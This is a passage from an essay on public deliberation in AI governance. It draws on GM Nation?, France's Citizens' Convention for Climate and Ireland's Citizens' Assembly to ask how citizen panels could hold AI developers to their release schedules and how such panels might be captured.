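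The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes two ways people took part in a debate about GM crops. Anyone could come to the open meetings, which included six large regional and several hundred local events, and the organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms. They also recruited ten small groups of people who knew little about GM crops and had not been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, and its members explored the subject in the two weeks between meetings.

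Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Most people in the recruited groups had no fixed position. They saw more possible benefits, such as cheaper medicines, and wanted a delay instead of a ban. After two weeks of learning about the technology, they were more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks.

After the British debate on GM crops, the evaluators commissioned a separate survey. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36% of respondents opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither. Opposition was therefore stronger at the open meetings than among the public as a whole. But the meetings did reflect the public's lack of enthusiasm for the crops, since the recruited groups didn't want early commercial growing either.

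In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in large farm trials, at least if farmers managed them as in the trials. She approved one GM maize in principle, on two conditions. An opposition MP asked what the point of the public debate had been if the government was going to ignore it. Beckett replied that it was never meant to be a referendum (Hansard, 2004).

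The debate's influence on this decision is hard to find. Beckett based the distinction between the crops on the trials, which had measured effects on farmland wildlife, so she might have reached the same result without the debate. The debate may have had more influence on the terms of the decision. She promised a code of practice with legal backing for farmers who grew GM crops, and said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for other farmers. She cited the public's wish for strong regulation, but an official advisory commission had also recommended the code.

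The maize never reached commercial farms. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*. Bayer said the conditions of Beckett's approval made the crop uneconomic. If public pressure helped to make those conditions strict, the debate had more effect than the approval suggests.

### Assemblies in France and Ireland

President Macron asked the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Ter-Minassian (2025) reports in *Democratizing AI Governance* that he made the bolder promise to submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation.

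The members made 149 proposals, and Macron rejected three of them soon afterwards. Ter-Minassian writes that the government changed or did not carry out most of the rest, and that its 2021 climate law weakened several important ones. In March 2021, the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged. The government claimed a much higher share, partly by counting proposals it had adopted only in part. At their last session, the members rated the government's response about three out of ten.

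Even if Macron had fully kept his promise, parliament could have amended or rejected the bills. The convention's members also wanted to write environmental protection into the constitution, which required the two houses to agree on the same text before a referendum. The houses didn't agree, so there was no referendum. The convention still had a clearer influence than "GM Nation?", because a law drew on its work.

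Ireland's parliament created a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, with 99 members and a judge as chair, and first asked it about the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament said beforehand that a committee of both houses would examine the assembly's report, and that the government would respond to each recommendation and say when it expected to hold any referendum it accepted.

According to the *First Report and Recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly* (2017), 64% of the members who voted in Ireland's assembly wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, though many of them only up to a certain stage of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee recommended repealing the ban, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018.

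Campaigners had demanded a referendum for years and might have got one without the assembly. But the assembly probably affected the terms, because its members were ordinary citizens who had studied the subject and supported broader exceptions than many politicians had expected.

The referendum also addresses the complaint that 99 people shouldn't decide for a whole country, because Irish voters can reject changes that began with an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments, one on the family and one on care, by large margins. A later assembly had called for changes in both areas, but the government had written its own wording.

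### Whether people accept a decision more easily after a consultation

Some decision-makers consult the public because they hope it will make a decision easier to accept. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, tested whether it does with 2,138 members of a Belgian survey panel and 228 company leaders. Each participant read one of five versions of an invented newspaper article about a European agency that wanted to ban conventional plastic from food packaging. The versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. Participants then rated the procedure and the decision, and Beyers and Arras converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1.

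| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens' rating of the procedure |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 |
| The public, through an open consultation | 0.44 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 |

Citizens thought consulting only business was no better than consulting nobody. The White House briefed only invited companies on its framework for reviewing AI models, so the public may disapprove of that process too.

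People rated the decision itself at about 0.7 on average, and none of the five versions significantly changed that rating. Ter-Minassian cites the experiment as evidence that inclusive consultation can make regulation more legitimate, but the experiment supports this only for the procedure.

Beyers and Arras see one sign that the procedure affected how people viewed the decision. Citizens who approved of the procedure were more likely to accept the ban, and this link was strongest among people on the political right, who liked the ban least. But the experiment randomized which article people read, not what they thought of the procedure, so some people may have rated the procedure lower because they disliked the ban.

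Their own figures support this doubt. On average, a one-point rise in the rating of the procedure went with a rise of 0.51 in the rating of the decision. The mixed committee raised the first rating by 0.17. If approval of the procedure caused acceptance of the decision, the mixed committee should have raised acceptance by:

0.51 × 0.17 ≈ 0.09

The measured effect was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. Most of the link probably isn't causal, unless the committee also made people like the decision less in some other way.

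The article never told readers whether the agency had followed the advice. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere varied this in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), an experiment with about 3,000 people in Belgium. Compared with when politicians decided alone, political support tended to be higher when the government fully adopted a citizens' panel's recommendations and lower when it didn't adopt them. A developer that convenes a panel and overrules it may therefore end up with less public support than if it hadn't convened one.

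Giving reasons for a decision might limit the damage. Beyers and Arras note in their review of earlier experiments that explaining the reasons for a policy had more positive effects than describing how officials decided on it.

Public acceptance of a decision is a poor measure of the public's influence on it. Hirschl and Hudson note in *A Fair Process Matters* that people widely believe public participation gives citizens a sense of owning a new constitution, but that research finds it has little effect on the constitution's content. A developer could similarly win acceptance for an override that the public did nothing to shape.

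### What ties a decider to the answer

The four cases differ in five features that make a public answer harder to ignore.

| Feature | Facebook | GM Nation? | French convention | Irish assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise made beforehand | To obey the vote if turnout reached 30% | To take lay views into account | To submit proposals "without a filter" | To answer every recommendation |
| Duty to give reasons | None | A minister's promise to respond | None that members could enforce | Yes, under parliament's resolution |
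| Control of money and agenda | Facebook had both | Government paid, and an independent board ran the debate | Government paid and set the question, and members chose the measures | Parliament set the topics, and the state paid |
| Default without agreement | Facebook's draft took effect | No GM crop without approval | Existing law stayed | The abortion ban stayed |
| Route to a court or ballot | A user vote that Facebook could abolish | None of its own | A referendum, if both houses agreed on a text | A referendum before any change to the constitution |

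What happens if nobody acts matters most for a release. Members of the French and Irish assemblies wanted to change the law, so politicians could defeat them by doing nothing. In an override, the developer wants the change. If the release schedule stands until a public body agrees to depart from it, the developer can't win by ignoring that body. It should therefore be easier to give the public real power over overrides than over climate policy, where somebody has to write and pass dozens of laws after the assembly ends.

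Suppose 70 of the 100 members of a citizens' panel vote against skipping a stage. Under a rule like Facebook's, the developer would call the vote advisory because only a tiny share of its users had taken part. A developer following the British example would say it had listened, and might add a safeguard. A chief executive who had made Macron's promise would pass the panel's decision to the board, which could change it. The developer would have to stay at the current stage only under a default like Ireland's and a duty to answer each objection.

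The proposals for AI have some of these features but rarely all of them. A legal right to comment can require the developer to reply and allow a challenge in court, but the release goes ahead once the developer has replied. Frazier's council would have a fixed mandate backed by federal contracts, though a government agency would control much of its information. Landemore and Tang's global assembly would be independent, but nobody would have to answer it. The standing panel described in the last section has the right default, but it would also need the power to add questions to its own agenda and a budget that the developer can't cut, such as one funded by a levy that a public agency collects.

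Whatever the arrangement, the developer must not be able to repeal it alone, as Facebook did. A law would prevent that. A contract with an outside body could too, if the body had to agree to any change and could sue.

### Whether binding power invites capture

Giving a public body real power gives people a reason to try to control it. After "GM Nation?", the trade association for British GM companies claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the feedback forms. The debate's chairman rejected this, as McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. In France, activists lobbied members of the climate convention near the building where they met, and some members felt the experts were steering them. Companies can do the same with more money, and Beyers and Arras note that consultations generally attract specialised business interests.

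Keeping the public's role advisory doesn't prevent capture. It mainly changes whom lobbyists have to persuade.

A lottery also makes a public body much harder to pack than an open debate. Suppose that 20,000 committed campaigners want to influence a decision in the United States. If they each sent a form to a debate that received 37,000, they would be the majority. Now suppose that organisers draw an assembly of 100 by lot, that every campaigner would accept an invitation, and that only 4% of the other 270 million adults would. Campaigners would make up about 0.19% of the volunteers, and the chance that even one of them got a seat would be:

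1 − (1 − 0.0019)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

After a panel's members are drawn by lot, a company could still approach them directly. Organisers can keep the names private until the vote and ban outside contact, and the law could punish bribing members as it does bribing jurors. The experts and staff who brief the members are an easier target because they stay on from one panel to the next. Panels therefore need the power to replace them.

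Limiting what a panel can decide would limit the damage from capture. If its only power is to allow or refuse an override of the developer's announced schedule, a rival that captured it could at worst hold the developer to that schedule. This could still do harm when the model is a defensive tool. A developer that captured the panel would get the early release it could have approved alone if there were no panel.

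But the developer could also say that the public had agreed to the release, which would make the release harder to criticise. As a safeguard, Ovadya and colleagues suggest making a process binding only for a fixed period, such as two years. Before a panel's power is renewed, outsiders could compare its decisions with what later happened and find out who had briefed its members.
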